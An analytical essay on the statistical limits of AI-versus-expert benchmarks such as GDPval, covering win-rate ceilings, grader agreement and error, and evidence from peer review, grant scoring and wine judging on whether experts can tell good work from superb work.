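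Both models also rank everything on a single scale from worse to better, which *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley–Terry model* (2023) calls a "uni-dimensional rating". Professional work has more than one dimension. In GDPval, Claude did particularly well on layout, and GPT-5 did better on plain text. If graders care about different things depending on which pieces of work they are comparing, A can beat B, B can beat C and C can beat A, and no set of ratings can reproduce that. Bradley fitted the Bradley–Terry model to many taste tests and consumer trials and usually found that it worked well. When it didn't, one of the products often had a characteristic that the others lacked. Recognizably machine-made work might cause the same problem.

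With enough data, researchers can check the model's fit using Bradley's test, which compares the observed results for every pair with those the ratings predict. Bradley applied it to 372 tastings of four versions of a food product and found no reason to doubt the model. But the number of independent checks for t items is (t − 1)(t − 2)/2, which is zero for two items. One AI and one group of experts produce one win rate, and some rating gap will always fit it perfectly. Adding more AI models doesn't help if graders compare each of them only with the experts, because each new win rate adds another unknown rating. Researchers therefore can't use GDPval's published win rates to check whether the conversion is right for GDPval.

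### Why the top of the scale is uninformative

The conversion is still useful for showing how much an improvement in the AI raises its win rate. If the AI starts level with the experts, an improvement of one standard deviation takes its win rate from 50% to 76%. On 220 tasks with one verdict each, that is 57 more wins. If it starts three standard deviations ahead, the same improvement takes it from 98.3% to 99.8%, which is about three more wins.

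GPT-5.5 is in between. Taken at face value, its 84.9% puts it about 1.5 standard deviations ahead, although the true lead is probably smaller because the figure includes ties. One more standard deviation would raise it to 96%, and another to 99.3%, so the win rate can clearly show perhaps one or two more improvements of that size before further gains become hard to see.

Differences between models become hard to see partly because of chance. A test uses a sample of tasks, and another sample would have given a somewhat different score. With 220 independent verdicts and a true win rate of 85%, the usual 95% margin of error is about 4.7 points either way. With 1,980 independent verdicts, it would be 1.6 points. GDPval's 1,980 verdicts per model rest on only 220 tasks, so the real margin is somewhere between the two. GPT-5.5's lead of 1.9 points over GPT-5.4 is small by either standard. But comparing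 two models on the same tasks cancels some of this chance variation, because expert work that is easy to beat helps both models.

As a win rate approaches 100%, each additional percentage point corresponds to a larger difference in quality. With one verdict on each of 220 tasks, a model that wins 218 has an implied lead of 3.3 standard deviations. The lead is 3.7 with 219 wins and infinite with 220. Around parity, one extra win adds less than 0.02 standard deviations. The difference between 218 and 219 wins might be due to one grader who disliked a chart.

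Even a perfect score would leave a model's true win rate uncertain. A model with a true win rate of 99% has about an 11% chance of winning all 220 tasks, and a model with a true rate of 99.9% has an 80% chance. After 220 wins, we could say with 95% confidence only that the true rate is above 98.6%, which means a lead of at least 3.1 standard deviations, with no upper bound. The full set of 1,320 tasks would make the two models easier to tell apart, because the first would be expected to lose about 13 tasks and the second only one or two. But this would work only if graders almost never chose the worse deliverable by mistake.

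In 1927, Thurstone warned that proportions of .99 and .55 "are not equally reliable," and his weighting formula gives the first about a ninth of the weight of the second. In the nationality study, he dropped every proportion above .97 or below .03. By that rule, a GDPval win rate of 98% would be too unreliable to use. He added that when two items are far apart, so many results come out at zero or 100% that the scaling can't be done satisfactorily.

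Bradley supposes that products 2 and 3 in one of his taste tests had won every comparison with products 1 and 4. The estimated worth of the losers would then fall to zero, and only the 63 tastings that compared 2 and 3 directly would give any information about which of them was better. In the same way, if two AI models both won every comparison with human experts, those comparisons couldn't help anyone tell which model was better.

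### Parity with which experts?

A score at parity means that the AI does as well as the particular experts who wrote the references. GDPval's experts were probably better than the average member of their profession, and Patwardhan and colleagues note that median wages probably understate what such experts would cost. An AI that matches them is still far from matching the best experts.

If an AI's deliverables have the same distribution of quality as the sampled experts' deliverables, the AI wins half of its comparisons with a single expert. If it is instead compared with the best of five experts' attempts at the same task, each of the six deliverables is equally likely to be the best, so the AI wins one time in six, or 17%. Against the best of ten, it wins 9%. These rates hold whatever the shape of the distribution, provided that graders recognize the best deliverable. *TasteVal* keeps the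 best of at least two expert attempts, so such an AI would win at most a third of the time.

The same thing happens if the reference comes from one outstanding person. If a specialist's typical work is two standard deviations better than that of the sampled experts, an AI at parity with the sample would beat the specialist about 8% of the time. An AI that had caught up with the specialist would beat the sampled experts 92% of the time, and one that had caught up with somebody three standard deviations ahead would beat them 98% of the time. So as AI overtakes the best people in a profession, its win rate against good but ordinary experts rises only through the last few points below 100%, where the measurement is poorest.

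This hardly matters for some work, such as a routine market summary, which a client doesn't need from the best analyst in Europe. But when a few outstanding people produce most of the value, as in arguing a difficult appeal, the more important comparison is between AI and those people, and a win rate of 50% or even 85% doesn't provide it.

### The claim of no "upper limit"

Patwardhan and colleagues say GDPval has no "upper limit" because ever stronger models can replace the human reference. They contrast the win rate with "metrics that could saturate quickly", where scores soon get so close to the maximum that better models no longer stand out.

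The GDPval scores OpenAI has published cannot exceed 100%, because a win rate is the share of comparisons a model wins against a fixed set of human references. The practical limit may be lower, because a model can at best tie a reference that is already about as good as the task allows, and because graders make mistakes. In February 2026, less than five months after GDPval's release, Brand and Burnham compared it with two other tests of economically valuable work. The top score was already 74% on GDPval, compared with 30% on APEX-Agents and 4% on the Remote Labor Index, and they judged GDPval to be the closest of the three to saturation.

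The claim is sound as a description of the method, but only on the condition that Patwardhan and colleagues attach to it, which is that somebody keeps supplying a better reference. Graders can then go on comparing one deliverable with another, which a checklist or an answer key doesn't allow. But changing the reference changes what the score means. A win rate of 60% against last year's best model measures progress since last year, and no longer directly measures how AI compares with a human professional, which is the reason most people look at GDPval.

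### Rubrics have ceilings too

A rubric score can show how much better one piece of work is than another, which a win rate can't. But rubric scores also have a maximum, and a study from October 2026 reached it in the middle of an experiment.

*Human Baselines for Benchmarks* (Barton, 2026) describes how the company Mercor hired 12 licensed accountants, with about five and a half years' experience on average, to do simplified versions of four tasks from its own accounting test. Each task involved closing a company's month-end books by finding the right numbers in its working files, doing the calculations and delivering a table of results. Mercor planned to measure how much AI helps accountants, but the AI models scored perfectly on their own, which left, in Barton's words, "no room to measure uplift". Mercor compared unaided accountants with AI instead.

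The accountants averaged about 37%, with results on single tasks ranging from zero to about 90%, and most attempts took between half an hour and three hours. Claude Opus 5 scored 100% on all 20 of its attempts and finished each in under ten minutes. Eighteen months earlier, the best models were below the accountants' average. OpenAI's o3 passed it in spring 2025, and GPT-5 later reached about 69%. Up to that point, the rubric could measure whether AI had overtaken the accountants and by how much. It can't do the same for Claude Opus 5 and its successors, because several recent models score at or near 100% and a much better model couldn't score above 100%.

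The human average was low partly because Mercor had originally designed the tasks to make AI models fail. They contained realistic requirements that were easy to miss, and because these built on one another, a single overlooked number could ruin the score. The people who wrote the tasks expected a junior accountant to get 30% and a mid-level one 55%, so the participants did roughly as predicted. They also had no colleagues to ask and no previous knowledge of the company. Barton says that the tasks tested what AI is best at, such as following detailed instructions, and that the results don't mean accountants can be replaced. The 37% figure measures how unaided people do on this kind of test, not how much of their ordinary work accountants get right.

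Mercor sells training data and evaluations, including harder tests, so it has a commercial interest in finding that existing tests are too easy. Fortune (2026) reports that it hired 30,000 contractors in a year, among them people who rate AI output. However, Barton states the study's weaknesses openly and says that Mercor considered not publishing it for fear of misinterpretation. The main weakness is the study's size, because twenty perfect attempts at four tasks, though strong evidence about those tasks, are weak evidence about accounting in general.

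Models can still improve on the full accounting test. It has 100 tasks with 1,475 criteria, and the highest score is 71.5%, according to Mercor's *The AI Productivity Index for Accounting*. Mercor's *APEX Benchmarks* lists Gemini 4 Argon at that score and two other models within about a point of it, with a margin of error of nearly 5 points either way. A test can therefore fail to rank the leading models well before any of them gets near the maximum. The gap to 100% is also shrinking. In the analysis that Mercor (2026) published when it launched the test at the end of July, Claude Fable 5 reached 56% with a budget of $50 per run.

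AI models already score at or near the maximum on some other tests. OpenAI announced in September 2026 that GPT-6 Astra had scored 98% on the hardest level of FrontierMath, a collection of advanced mathematics problems, and 100% on ExploitBench, a security test.

When scores on a rubric reach the maximum, its makers can write harder tasks, much as the makers of a comparison test can look for a stronger reference. Barton says some tasks now take many experts tens of hours to build, and one person couldn't complete them without similar time and help. An ordinary accountant would score very low on such a task, and the score would be a poor measure of how well that accountant does the job.

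## How far graders agree with one another

A win rate would have a ceiling even if graders always recognized the better deliverable. In practice, two experts comparing the same deliverables often pick different winners, and if one deliverable is better, one of the experts is wrong. Such mistakes lower the highest win rate an AI can reach.

### What 71% agreement means

Patwardhan and colleagues score a verdict as 1 if the grader prefers the AI deliverable, 0 if the grader prefers the expert's, and 0.5 for a tie. If H₁ and H₂ are two graders' verdicts on the same AI deliverable, inter-rater agreement is the mean of

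1 − |H₁ − H₂|

A pair of graders scores 1 if they give the same verdict, 0 if they pick opposite winners, and 0.5 if only one of them calls a tie. The researchers averaged these scores over all pairs of graders for each deliverable, then over deliverables, and got 70.8%. This figure excludes 12 of the 220 tasks, which their model grader could not handle reliably.

With three graders and no ties, either all three agree, which scores 100%, or they split two to one, which scores 33% because only one of the three pairs agrees. An average of 71% would mean that graders were unanimous on about 56% of deliverables and split on 44%.

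### Correcting for chance

Graders who didn't look at the work at all would still agree some of the time. Suppose two of them give verdicts at random, each with 40% wins, 10% ties and 50% losses. The chance that they give the same verdict is

0.4² + 0.1² + 0.5² = 0.42

If two graders guessed at random, each calling a tie 10% of the time and otherwise picking either side equally often, they would give the same verdict with probability 0.1² + 2 × 0.45² = 0.415. The chance that exactly one of them calls a tie is 2 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.18, which earns half credit and adds 0.09. Their agreement would be about 51%, so the 71% that real experts reached should be compared with that figure rather than zero.

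The usual correction is a statistic called kappa, which is 0 for agreement at the level of chance and 1 for perfect agreement:

κ = (observed − chance) / (1 − chance) = (0.71 − 0.51) / (1 − 0.51) ≈ 0.41

Patwardhan and colleagues do not report kappa, which they consider less directly applicable because their verdicts have an order, with a tie between a win and a loss. But weighted kappa is designed for ordered verdicts, and with linear weights it gives the same partial credit as their own formula. Using it to correct for chance makes the agreement look a good deal lower.

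A large difference in raw agreement can disappear after correcting for chance. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), scientists assessed individual points from human and AI reviews of papers in Nature-family journals. Pairs of scientists agreed 85.8% of the time on whether a point was correct and 59.9% of the time on how significant it was. But kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was similar for the two, at 0.28 for correctness and 0.31 for significance. Because the scientists judged most points correct, they would often have agreed on correctness by chance. A kappa of 0.28 implies that this would have happened about 80% of the time.

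One weakness of kappa is that a few disagreements can lower it sharply when nearly all verdicts are the same. Gwet's AC1, an alternative that assumes less chance agreement in such cases, was 0.82 for correctness. The two measures differ less when verdicts are more evenly split. For the invented split above, AC1 is 0.44 and kappa is 0.41.

### Agreement in other expert evaluations

Experts agree most when the question is narrow. *MKA* (2026), a test of AI agents on professional tasks, had experts mark work against pass-or-fail criteria and used GDPval's formula to measure their agreement. Chance agreement would have been about 58%, but the experts agreed almost completely, with a kappa of 0.996. Two analysts can easily agree that a market summary has the wrong vacancy rate for Prague, but they are much more likely to disagree about whether that error matters more than an unclear recommendation.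 An overall verdict depends on such judgements, and when graders use a rubric, whoever wrote it has already made them.

Agreement can be very low when experts give overall scores. In *MedSkillAudit* (2026), two experts assessed 75 add-on skills for AI agents that do medical research. They put a skill in the same category 37.3% of the time, with a weighted kappa of 0.27. Their scores differed by 13.8 points on average and by as much as 50.6. *MedSkillAudit* attributes this partly to the experts not having shared examples to align their standards beforehand. Side-by-side comparison avoids some of this problem, since a strict grader and a lenient one can still prefer the same deliverable.

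Disagreement between graders weakens a conclusion more when it is large relative to the difference being measured. *Skill-Augmented AI Agents for Medical Research Analysis* (2026) tested whether giving AI agents skills improved their analyses of lung-cancer data. Analyses made with skills scored 0.39 points higher for overall quality, but the two experts' ratings of the same analysis differed by 0.67 points on average. The intraclass correlation, which is close to 1 when most of the variation in scores comes from real differences between the pieces of work, was −0.15. Negative values can occur in small samples when the work is of similar quality. The paper presents its results as exploratory, which seems right.

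Raters who agree only moderately can still detect a larger difference. In *A bilingual AI audiologist built through rubric-guided closed-loop engineering outperforms human audiologists* (2026), four raters scored simulated cases without knowing whether an AI or a human had handled them. The intraclass correlation for a single rater was 0.57, but every rater scored the AI higher on average, and the result held whichever rater the researchers left out. GDPval's graders seem to fall somewhere between these cases, but the comparison is rough because the studies use different tasks and statistics.

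### Second opinions on GPT-5's losses

Patwardhan and colleagues had new experts re-examine GPT-5's losses. In about 23% of cases, the new expert disagreed with the original grader and thought the AI's work was better. About 29% of the ratings were "bad" or "catastrophic", and the remaining 48% or so were "acceptable but subpar", the most common rating. The new experts therefore considered roughly seven in ten of the losing deliverables usable.

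The 23% is about what we would expect from the agreement figure. If two graders pick opposite winners 29% of the time, then in half of those cases, or 14.5% of all comparisons, the first grader picks the human's work and the second picks the AI's. GPT-5 lost about 61% of its comparisons, so the second grader would pick the AI's work in about 24% of those losses (14.5 / 61).

Adding these reversals to GPT-5's score would be a mistake, because the researchers sent only the losses for a second opinion. The reversals amount to about 14 points, enough to lift its win-or-tie rate from 38.8% to above 50%. If the researchers had also sent the wins and ties, the same rate of disagreement would have turned about 37% of them into losses, cancelling out the gain.

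The second opinions may not have been independent either. The option for overruling the original verdict mentions the earlier grader and the "model completion", so the new experts may have known both that verdict and which deliverable was the AI's. Some may have hesitated to overrule a colleague. The new experts also had no option to call a tie.

### Why agreement falls as models improve

Graders agreed most often on work by the least capable models. Patwardhan and colleagues explain that weak models' work is easier to distinguish from an expert's and less likely to be preferred.

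Part of the pattern is arithmetic, because when nearly every verdict goes against the AI, graders will often agree by chance. The table shows the agreement expected by chance at several models' scores, and what kappa would be if graders agreed 71% of the time on each model. The calculations count GPT-4o's whole score as wins and assume that GPT-5.5 tied as often as GPT-5.2.

| Model | Wins / ties / losses | Chance agreement | Kappa at 71% agreement |
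|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.5% / 0% / 87.5% | 78% | −0.33 |
| GPT-5 | 35.5% / 3.3% / 61.2% | 53% | 0.38 |
| GPT-5.2 | 49.8% / 21.1% / 29.1% | 54% | 0.36 |
| GPT-5.5 | 64% / 21% / 15% | 64% | 0.19 |

Graders who are equally good at grading can also disagree more when the deliverables are closer in quality. In an example using Thurstone's model, a grader's perception of each deliverable varies with a standard deviation of one point. If the expert's work is two points better, a grader prefers it 92% of the time, and two graders agree 85% of the time. If it is half a point better, a grader prefers it 64% of the time, and two graders agree only 54% of the time.

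We should expect graders to agree less as AI work approaches experts' work in quality, so falling agreement isn't evidence that graders have become worse. But it doesn't show that they are good enough, either, because graders will also disagree when two deliverables differ in an important way that they can't see. To tell these explanations apart, researchers need pairs for which they already know which deliverable is better.

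If AI has moved well ahead of the experts and graders can tell, agreement should rise again, for the same reasons it was high for GPT-4o. If agreement stayed near 71% while the score reached 85%, that would suggest graders mostly disagree about which tasks the AI lost. Publishing an agreement figure with each new score would therefore be useful.

### How errors lower the ceiling

With a few assumptions, the agreement figure gives an estimate of how often graders are wrong. Suppose that every comparison has a correct answer, that there are no ties, and that each grader independently gets the answer wrong with probability e. Two graders agree if both are right or both are wrong, so

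(1 − e)² + e² = 0.71

This gives e ≈ 0.176, or an error rate of about 18%. If the AI's work is truly better on a share t of the tasks, its observed win rate is

t × (1 − e) + (1 − t) × e

In this model, graders credit the AI with a win on most tasks where its work is better and, by mistake, on some where it is worse. Its highest possible expected win rate on GDPval is therefore 1 − e, or about 82%, which it reaches when its work is better on every task (t = 1).

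Errors of this kind pull every score towards 50%, so a weak AI scores too high and a strong one too low. If we treat win-or-tie rates as the observed rates and solve for t, GPT-5's 38.8% becomes 33% and GPT-5.2's 70.9% becomes 82%. GPT-5.5's 84.9% becomes 104%, which is impossible.

### Why reported scores exceed 82%

OpenAI reported win-or-tie rates above 82% for both GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, so at least one of the assumptions must be wrong for these scores, and probably several are.

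Graders' error rate is not constant. If it were fixed at 18%, an AI whose work was worse than the experts' on every task would still win 18% of its comparisons through graders' mistakes, but GPT-4o scored 12.5% in the original GDPval results. A fixed rate of 18% would also limit an AI whose work was always better to a win rate of 82%. Graders make fewer mistakes when one deliverable is clearly better, so this limit rises as an AI's lead over the experts grows. An error rate of 15% would be low enough to allow GPT-5.5's score.

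For the 2025 comparisons, 82% was probably too high. If 42% of them were so easy that graders never made a mistake, and the other 58% were so close that graders chose at random, agreement would again be 71%, but the average error rate would be 29%. An AI that was better on every task would then win only 71% of the time.

Ties alone may explain most of the excess. The ceiling applies to a score in which every comparison has a winner, but OpenAI counts ties in the AI's favor. A grader who fails to notice that the AI's work is better and calls a tie therefore does not lower the AI's score. If 21% of GPT-5.5's comparisons were ties, giving each tie half credit would lower its score to about 74%, well under the ceiling.

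Graders' errors are also unlikely to be independent. Members of one profession have similar training and habits, so they tend to miss the same things. When two graders make the same mistake, it counts as agreement, so the true error rate is higher than 18%. Shared mistakes can raise or lower the AI's score, depending on which side they favor. If graders all overrate something that AI does well, such as a tidy layout, the AI's win rate can reach 100% without its work being better.

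The 2025 error rate may also not apply to the 2026 scores, since OpenAI doesn't state who or what graded the later models. For these reasons, 82% is best read as a rough indication of how much ordinary disagreement can distort a win rate. It doesn't prove that the graders were biased if a score is above it, or that the AI has reached the top if a score is just below it.

### Agreement is not accuracy

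Graders are reliable if they give the same verdicts as one another and valid if those verdicts are correct. Agreement measures only reliability.

Suppose the spreadsheet for the market summary lists advertised rents, which are rising. According to a note on the last sheet, landlords in several cities now give new tenants a year rent-free, so the rent they collect is falling. One summary takes this into account and advises the pension fund to reduce its holding. The other reports rising rents and advises the fund to keep its shares. Three analysts who always work from advertised rents compare the summaries, and all three prefer the second. All three are wrong despite agreeing, and ten more analysts with the same habit would only make the result look more secure.

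The equation for e has the same limitation. It has a second solution, 0.824, because graders who are wrong 82% of the time agree exactly as often as graders who are right 82% of the time. We choose the lower value because we assume that experts do better than a coin toss. That assumption is reasonable for most work, but we can't confirm it from the agreement figure.

Disagreement between graders puts a lower limit on their error rate. When two graders pick opposite winners and one deliverable is truly better, one of the graders is wrong. If that happens in 29% of pairs, at least 14.5% of all verdicts are wrong, whether or not the graders' errors are correlated. High agreement doesn't guarantee a low error rate, because both graders can pick the same wrong winner.

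Low agreement is also the easier problem to fix if the graders' errors are independent. In Yang and colleagues' test, lawyers picked the better answer in only 66.9% of single comparisons. With independent errors, two of them would have agreed just 56% of the time, yet their pooled verdicts closely matched the intended order of quality. Under the same assumption, if each GDPval grader is wrong 18% of the time, a majority vote of three would be wrong only about 8% of the time, which would raise the ceiling to 92%. A vote can't correct a mistake that most of the graders share. Finding such a mistake takes evidence from outside the grading, such as a flaw that researchers planted in the work or the result when somebody used it.

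## Whether graders can tell good work from superb work

Graders can agree with one another and still miss what makes one of two good deliverables better. Discrimination is a grader's ability to tell which of two deliverables is better when they differ by a given amount. This ability matters more as AI improves. Once an AI's work is as good as an ordinary expert's, further progress means going from good to superb, and a win rate reflects that progress only if graders can tell the two apart.

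### The argument for doubt

To rank two pieces of work, a grader has to notice where they differ and judge which version is better. This is easy when one has wrong totals or ignores half of the request. When both are good, the remaining differences are often that one draws on knowledge few people in the profession have, addresses a problem nobody has raised yet, or leaves something out. A grader without the relevant knowledge either misses the difference or can't tell which version is right. The verdict then depends on chance, taste, or surface features such as layout.

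The argument is plausible, but it can fail in several ways. Some superb work is better in ways anyone can see, such as a much clearer explanation. A grader may also learn the missing fact from the deliverable. It is also hard to prove that graders are worse at judging top work, because graders disagree more about any close comparison.

### A tax memo without a deadline

Surge AI's *DAYJOB* (2026), a test of AI agents on professional tax work, includes a case in which an omission separates good work from superb work. A client named Anna moved out of her condo in August 2024 and asks whether closing the sale in October 2026 or January 2027 would be better for her taxes. Under the usual US rules, up to $250,000 of her gain is tax-free if she lived in the condo for at least two of the five years before the sale.

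An AI agent correctly told Anna that either date would meet the residence requirement, but it didn't tell her that she would stop meeting it around the end of August 2027. The five-year window moves forward with the date of sale, so for a later sale it would no longer include the full two years from August 2022 to August 2024. If a buyer pulled out and she decided to rent out the condo for a year, she could lose the exemption without knowing she had been at risk.

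The memo looks complete to a grader who doesn't have the rule in mind. It answers the question, deals with both dates and reaches the right conclusion, and nothing in it suggests that a third date matters. A tax adviser who knows the rule well might spot the omission in seconds.

In five attempts each, OpenAI's Astra never gave the deadline and Anthropic's Claude Opus always did. Surge AI has tax experts write the criteria for each task in advance, so it does not rely on graders to notice such omissions. An attempt passes only if it meets at least 95% of the criteria, and the best model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, passes 10.8% of the time. Human advisers might also fail many of these tasks, so the pass rate is weak evidence about whether AI is better than they are. But an AI could plausibly win most of its comparisons with experts and still leave out things a careful specialist would include.

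### Quality gaps and grader noise

Thurstone's model makes the argument more precise. If one deliverable is better than another by d points, and a grader's impression of each varies with standard deviation s, the chance that the grader prefers the better one is

P(correct) = Φ(d / (√2 · s))

where Φ(x) is the share of a normal curve that lies below x standard deviations above the mean.

| Quality gap d | Correct verdicts, s = 1 | Correct verdicts, s = 3 |
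|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 64% | 55% |
| 1 | 76% | 59% |
| 2 | 92% | 68% |
| 4 | 99.8% | 83% |

When the gap is one point, tripling the noise from s = 1 to s = 3 lowers the share of correct verdicts from 76% to 59%. Two graders who are each right 59% of the time agree on 52% of comparisons, barely more than the 50% expected by chance. Noise also makes progress harder to detect. If an AI goes from one point ahead of the experts to two, its win rate rises by 16 percentage points when s is 1, but by only 9 when s is 3.

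More graders can make up for noise if their errors are independent. Averaging the impressions of n graders divides s by √n, so nine graders with s = 3 are as accurate as one grader with s = 1, and the share of correct verdicts returns to 76%. If the nine vote instead and the majority wins, the share is 72%, because a vote does not record how strong a preference is. Each GDPval deliverable has only three graders, and a majority of three such graders would be right 64% of the time.

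Averaging helps much less when graders share the same errors. If half of the variance in their impressions is common to the whole profession, nine graders with s = 3 are right only 62% of the time, and adding more graders never raises this above 63%.

A complete blind spot is worse still. Suppose one tax memo is a full point better because it includes the deadline, but none of the graders knows the rule, so they see no difference in quality. They will pick the better memo half the time, however many of them there are. Now suppose they find the extra date distracting and judge the better memo to be 0.3 points worse. With s = 1, a single grader picks it 42% of the time, and nine graders averaging their impressions pick it only 26% of the time.

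A study of 295 funding applications, presented at the Peer Review Congress, found that reviewers' average score ranked a funded application above an unfunded one 77% of the time. Using seven or more reviewers instead of four made little difference to this figure. It measures agreement with the funding board's decisions, not with the quality of the research.

### Two committees for the same papers

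Scientists have tested their judgement of one another's work more thoroughly than most professions have. The machine-learning conference NeurIPS twice sent about a tenth of its submissions to two separate committees. Cortes and Lawrence ran the 2014 experiment as that year's program chairs and revisit it in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021). The committees disagreed on whether to accept 43 (26%) of the 166 papers that completed the process. One committee accepted 43 papers and the other 44, but only 22 papers were on both lists.

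Cortes and Lawrence also separated the reviewers' scores into three parts:

score = quality of the paper + harshness or generosity of the reviewer + this reviewer's particular opinion of this paper

The variances were 1.28 for quality, 0.24 for harshness and 1.27 for particular opinions. "Quality" here means whatever the reviewers had in common, including any shared mistakes. In the model above, s was about one standard deviation of quality among the submissions. A reviewer comparing two papers one standard deviation apart would pick the better one 76% of the time. If the gap were a quarter as large, as it might easily be between two strong papers, the figure would be 57%.

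The 2021 experiment was larger. Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2023) report in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* that the committees disagreed about 203 of 882 papers, or 23.0%. Accepting papers at random at the same rate would have produced 35.1% disagreement. One committee rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted. The result seems typical of the field. *The Review Lottery* (2026), a study of reviewing at another conference, ICLR, simulated pairs of committees with three reviewers per paper and closely matched the 2021 figure.

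The committees seem to have agreed less about which papers were the very best. NeurIPS picks a few accepted papers for talks or "spotlights". One committee recommended 29 of the duplicated papers for these and the other recommended 25, and three papers were on both lists. Beygelzimer and colleagues calculate that the committees disagreed only 8% less than they would have by chance, compared with 35% less for ordinary acceptance. They conclude that a more selective conference would be more arbitrary.

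Sharing only three top picks is weaker evidence than it seems that the committees were poor at identifying the best papers. Random picks would have produced about one shared paper. Overlap also falls towards the top even if reviewers are equally good at every level, because few papers clear a very high bar and a small error can push any of them below it. Suppose each committee's opinion of a paper is its quality plus normally distributed noise, with just enough noise for the committees to agree on accepting 99 papers, as they did. They would then share about six top picks on average, and three or fewer about one time in eight. The committees may well have been worse at ranking the best papers, but there were too few of these to tell.

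The program chairs later showed senior committee members the other committee's reviews and asked why the decisions differed. Their answers covered 99 of the 203 disputed papers. In 48% of responses, the respondent considered the paper borderline and saw no real disagreement. In 45%, the respondent stood by the original decision, and in 7% the respondent sided with the other committee. In some cases, one committee had found an incorrect proof or very similar earlier work that the other had missed. These cases are the closest parallel to Anna's deadline, since a reviewer who doesn't know the earlier work has no reason to doubt that the paper is new.

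### Whether high scores predict success

Committees can agree and still be wrong, so Cortes and Lawrence checked the committees' judgments against how often other researchers had cited each paper in the seven years since the conference.

The correlation between reviewers' scores and citations (on a logarithmic scale) was 0.05 for the 414 accepted papers, with a standard error of 0.05, and 0.22 for the 680 rejected papers that the researchers could trace. One rejected paper had more citations than all but two of the accepted ones. The researchers conclude that reviewing in 2014 was "good for identifying poor papers, but poor for identifying good papers".

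Part of this contrast is again arithmetic, because a correlation shrinks when the scores cover a narrow range. If scores follow a bell curve and a conference accepts the top quarter, the accepted papers' scores are about two-thirds as spread out as the rejected papers' scores. The narrower spread alone would lower a correlation of 0.22 to about 0.15. The observed 0.05 is a little under two standard errors below 0.15, allowing for the uncertainty in both figures. This gap suggests, but doesn't establish, that reviewers were worse at ranking good papers than bad ones.

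Grant applications provide a much larger sample. *NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity* (Fang, Bowen and Casadevall, 2016) covers 102,740 grants that the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) funded and reviewers scored in the top 20 percentiles. Within this group, the scores accounted for about 1% of the variation in productivity. If we pick one grant at random from the more-cited half and one from the less-cited half, the more-cited grant has the better score about 54% of the time. Of the grants with the best possible score, 17% led to no citations.

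An earlier analysis of more than 130,000 NIH grants, including many with much worse scores, had found that better scores went with greater productivity. Fang and colleagues accept this for the full range, but argue that reviewers can separate strong applications from weak ones and can hardly rank the strong ones. They suggest that the NIH could identify the top 20% and then choose among them by lottery. In their own data, however, grants in the top 2 percentiles received significantly more citations than the rest, so reviewers seem to have recognized something about the very best applications and struggled to rank those just below.

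Reviewers of a grant application have to predict how the proposed research will turn out, while graders of a finished market summary have less to predict. The grant results are therefore better evidence of how well people predict research outcomes than of how well they judge finished work.

### Disagreement about good proposals

The best-known claim that reviewers can't tell good from great comes from a simulation of NIH grant review led by the psychologist Elizabeth Pier, which the University of Wisconsin–Madison reported under the title *Reviewers of NIH grants cannot distinguish the good from the great*. In the simulation, 43 reviewers assessed the same group of 25 applications, some of which the NIH had funded straight away and others only after revision. Reviewers of the same application did not agree on its quality. Each reviewer consistently gave worse scores to applications in which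 they had listed more weaknesses, but reviewers differed in how many weaknesses it took to reach a given score.

The labels in this study are questionable because an application counted as "excellent" if earlier NIH reviewers had liked it the first time. If those reviewers were as inconsistent as Pier's, some of the "good" applications were probably better than some of the "excellent" ones.

Erosheva, Martinková and Lee raise a more basic objection in *Local versus global inter-rater reliability*. They argue that scores given while considering the full range of proposals can't show whether reviewers can rank the best ones. They took 72 applications to a biomedical research program, each scored by three reviewers. Over all 72, the reliability of a single reviewer was 0.37 or 0.43, depending on the method of estimation. When they kept only the applications with the highest average scores, the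 estimates fell, in several cases to zero, although the reviewers and their scores were the same. Reviewers can therefore do a reasonable job overall even when their scores show zero agreement among excellent proposals. Erosheva and colleagues argue that rating only the top proposals should be a separate task.

Whether reviewers agree more about strong or weak work can depend on how agreement is measured. In *The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise on the Evaluation of Research Funding*, pairs of reviewers agreed 81–82% of the time on whether poorer applications deserved funding, but only 33–35% of the time for the top-scoring ones. Yet their scores were further apart for the poorer applications. Scores from 1.0 to 1.9 counted as worth funding and scores from 2.0 to 5.0 did not, so a small difference could put two reviewers on opposite sides of the cutoff for a top application, while a large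 one might leave them on the same side for a poor application.

High agreement among graders can also mislead. *Peer Review Evaluation Process of Marie Curie Actions* reports that reviewers of European research fellowships and training grants agreed closely, and attributes this partly to the high quality of the proposals. Reviewers who give nearly every proposal a high score will agree without distinguishing between the proposals.

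Discussion makes reviewers agree more, but not necessarily on the right answer. Carnes and Pier (2017), in *Studying NIH Grant Peer Review*, measured agreement on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. Agreement among individual reviewers was 0.08 at the start. After panels discussed the applications, it was 0.67 within panels and −0.05 between them. Each panel reached its own consensus, so nine graders who confer may give little more information than one.

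### The same wine three times

All of these studies have to separate a grader's noise from real differences between pieces of work. Having people judge the same thing more than once is simpler, because there is then no real difference to account for. Hodgson (2008) did this with expert wine judges from 2005 to 2008 in *An Examination of Judge Reliability at a major U.S. Wine Competition*. Panels of four judges received 30 wines at a time, including three samples poured from the same bottle. Between 65 and 70 judges took part each year.

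About 10% of the judges scored identical samples within a single medal group. Another 10% sometimes gave the same wine scores ranging from bronze to gold. The judges were also more consistent about wines they disliked than ones they liked. This fits the argument for doubting that graders can tell good work from superb work, and it is harder to explain by a narrow range of quality, since the samples were identical in both cases. In *How Expert are "Expert" Wine Judges?*, Hodgson later proposed that an expert should have a weighted kappa of at least 0.7, a standard that fewer than 30% of the judges in two studies would have met.

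Wine is probably harder to judge than most office work, because a judge can't look up whether a wine is good, whereas someone grading a market summary can check it against the spreadsheet. But anyone who runs comparisons could repeat Hodgson's test by giving graders the same two deliverables again a few months later.

### Whether it takes skill to recognize skill

The argument for doubt also assumes that people who lack a skill are bad at recognizing it in others. Kruger and Dunning tested this in *Unskilled and Unaware of It* (1999) by giving 84 Cornell students a 20-question grammar test. Some weeks later, they brought back 17 students from the bottom quarter and 19 from the top, and had each estimate how many questions five other students had answered correctly. The correlation between these estimates and the true scores averaged 0.37 for the weak students and 0.66 for the strong ones.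 The weak students were off by about 3.5 questions per test, and the strong ones by about 1.8.

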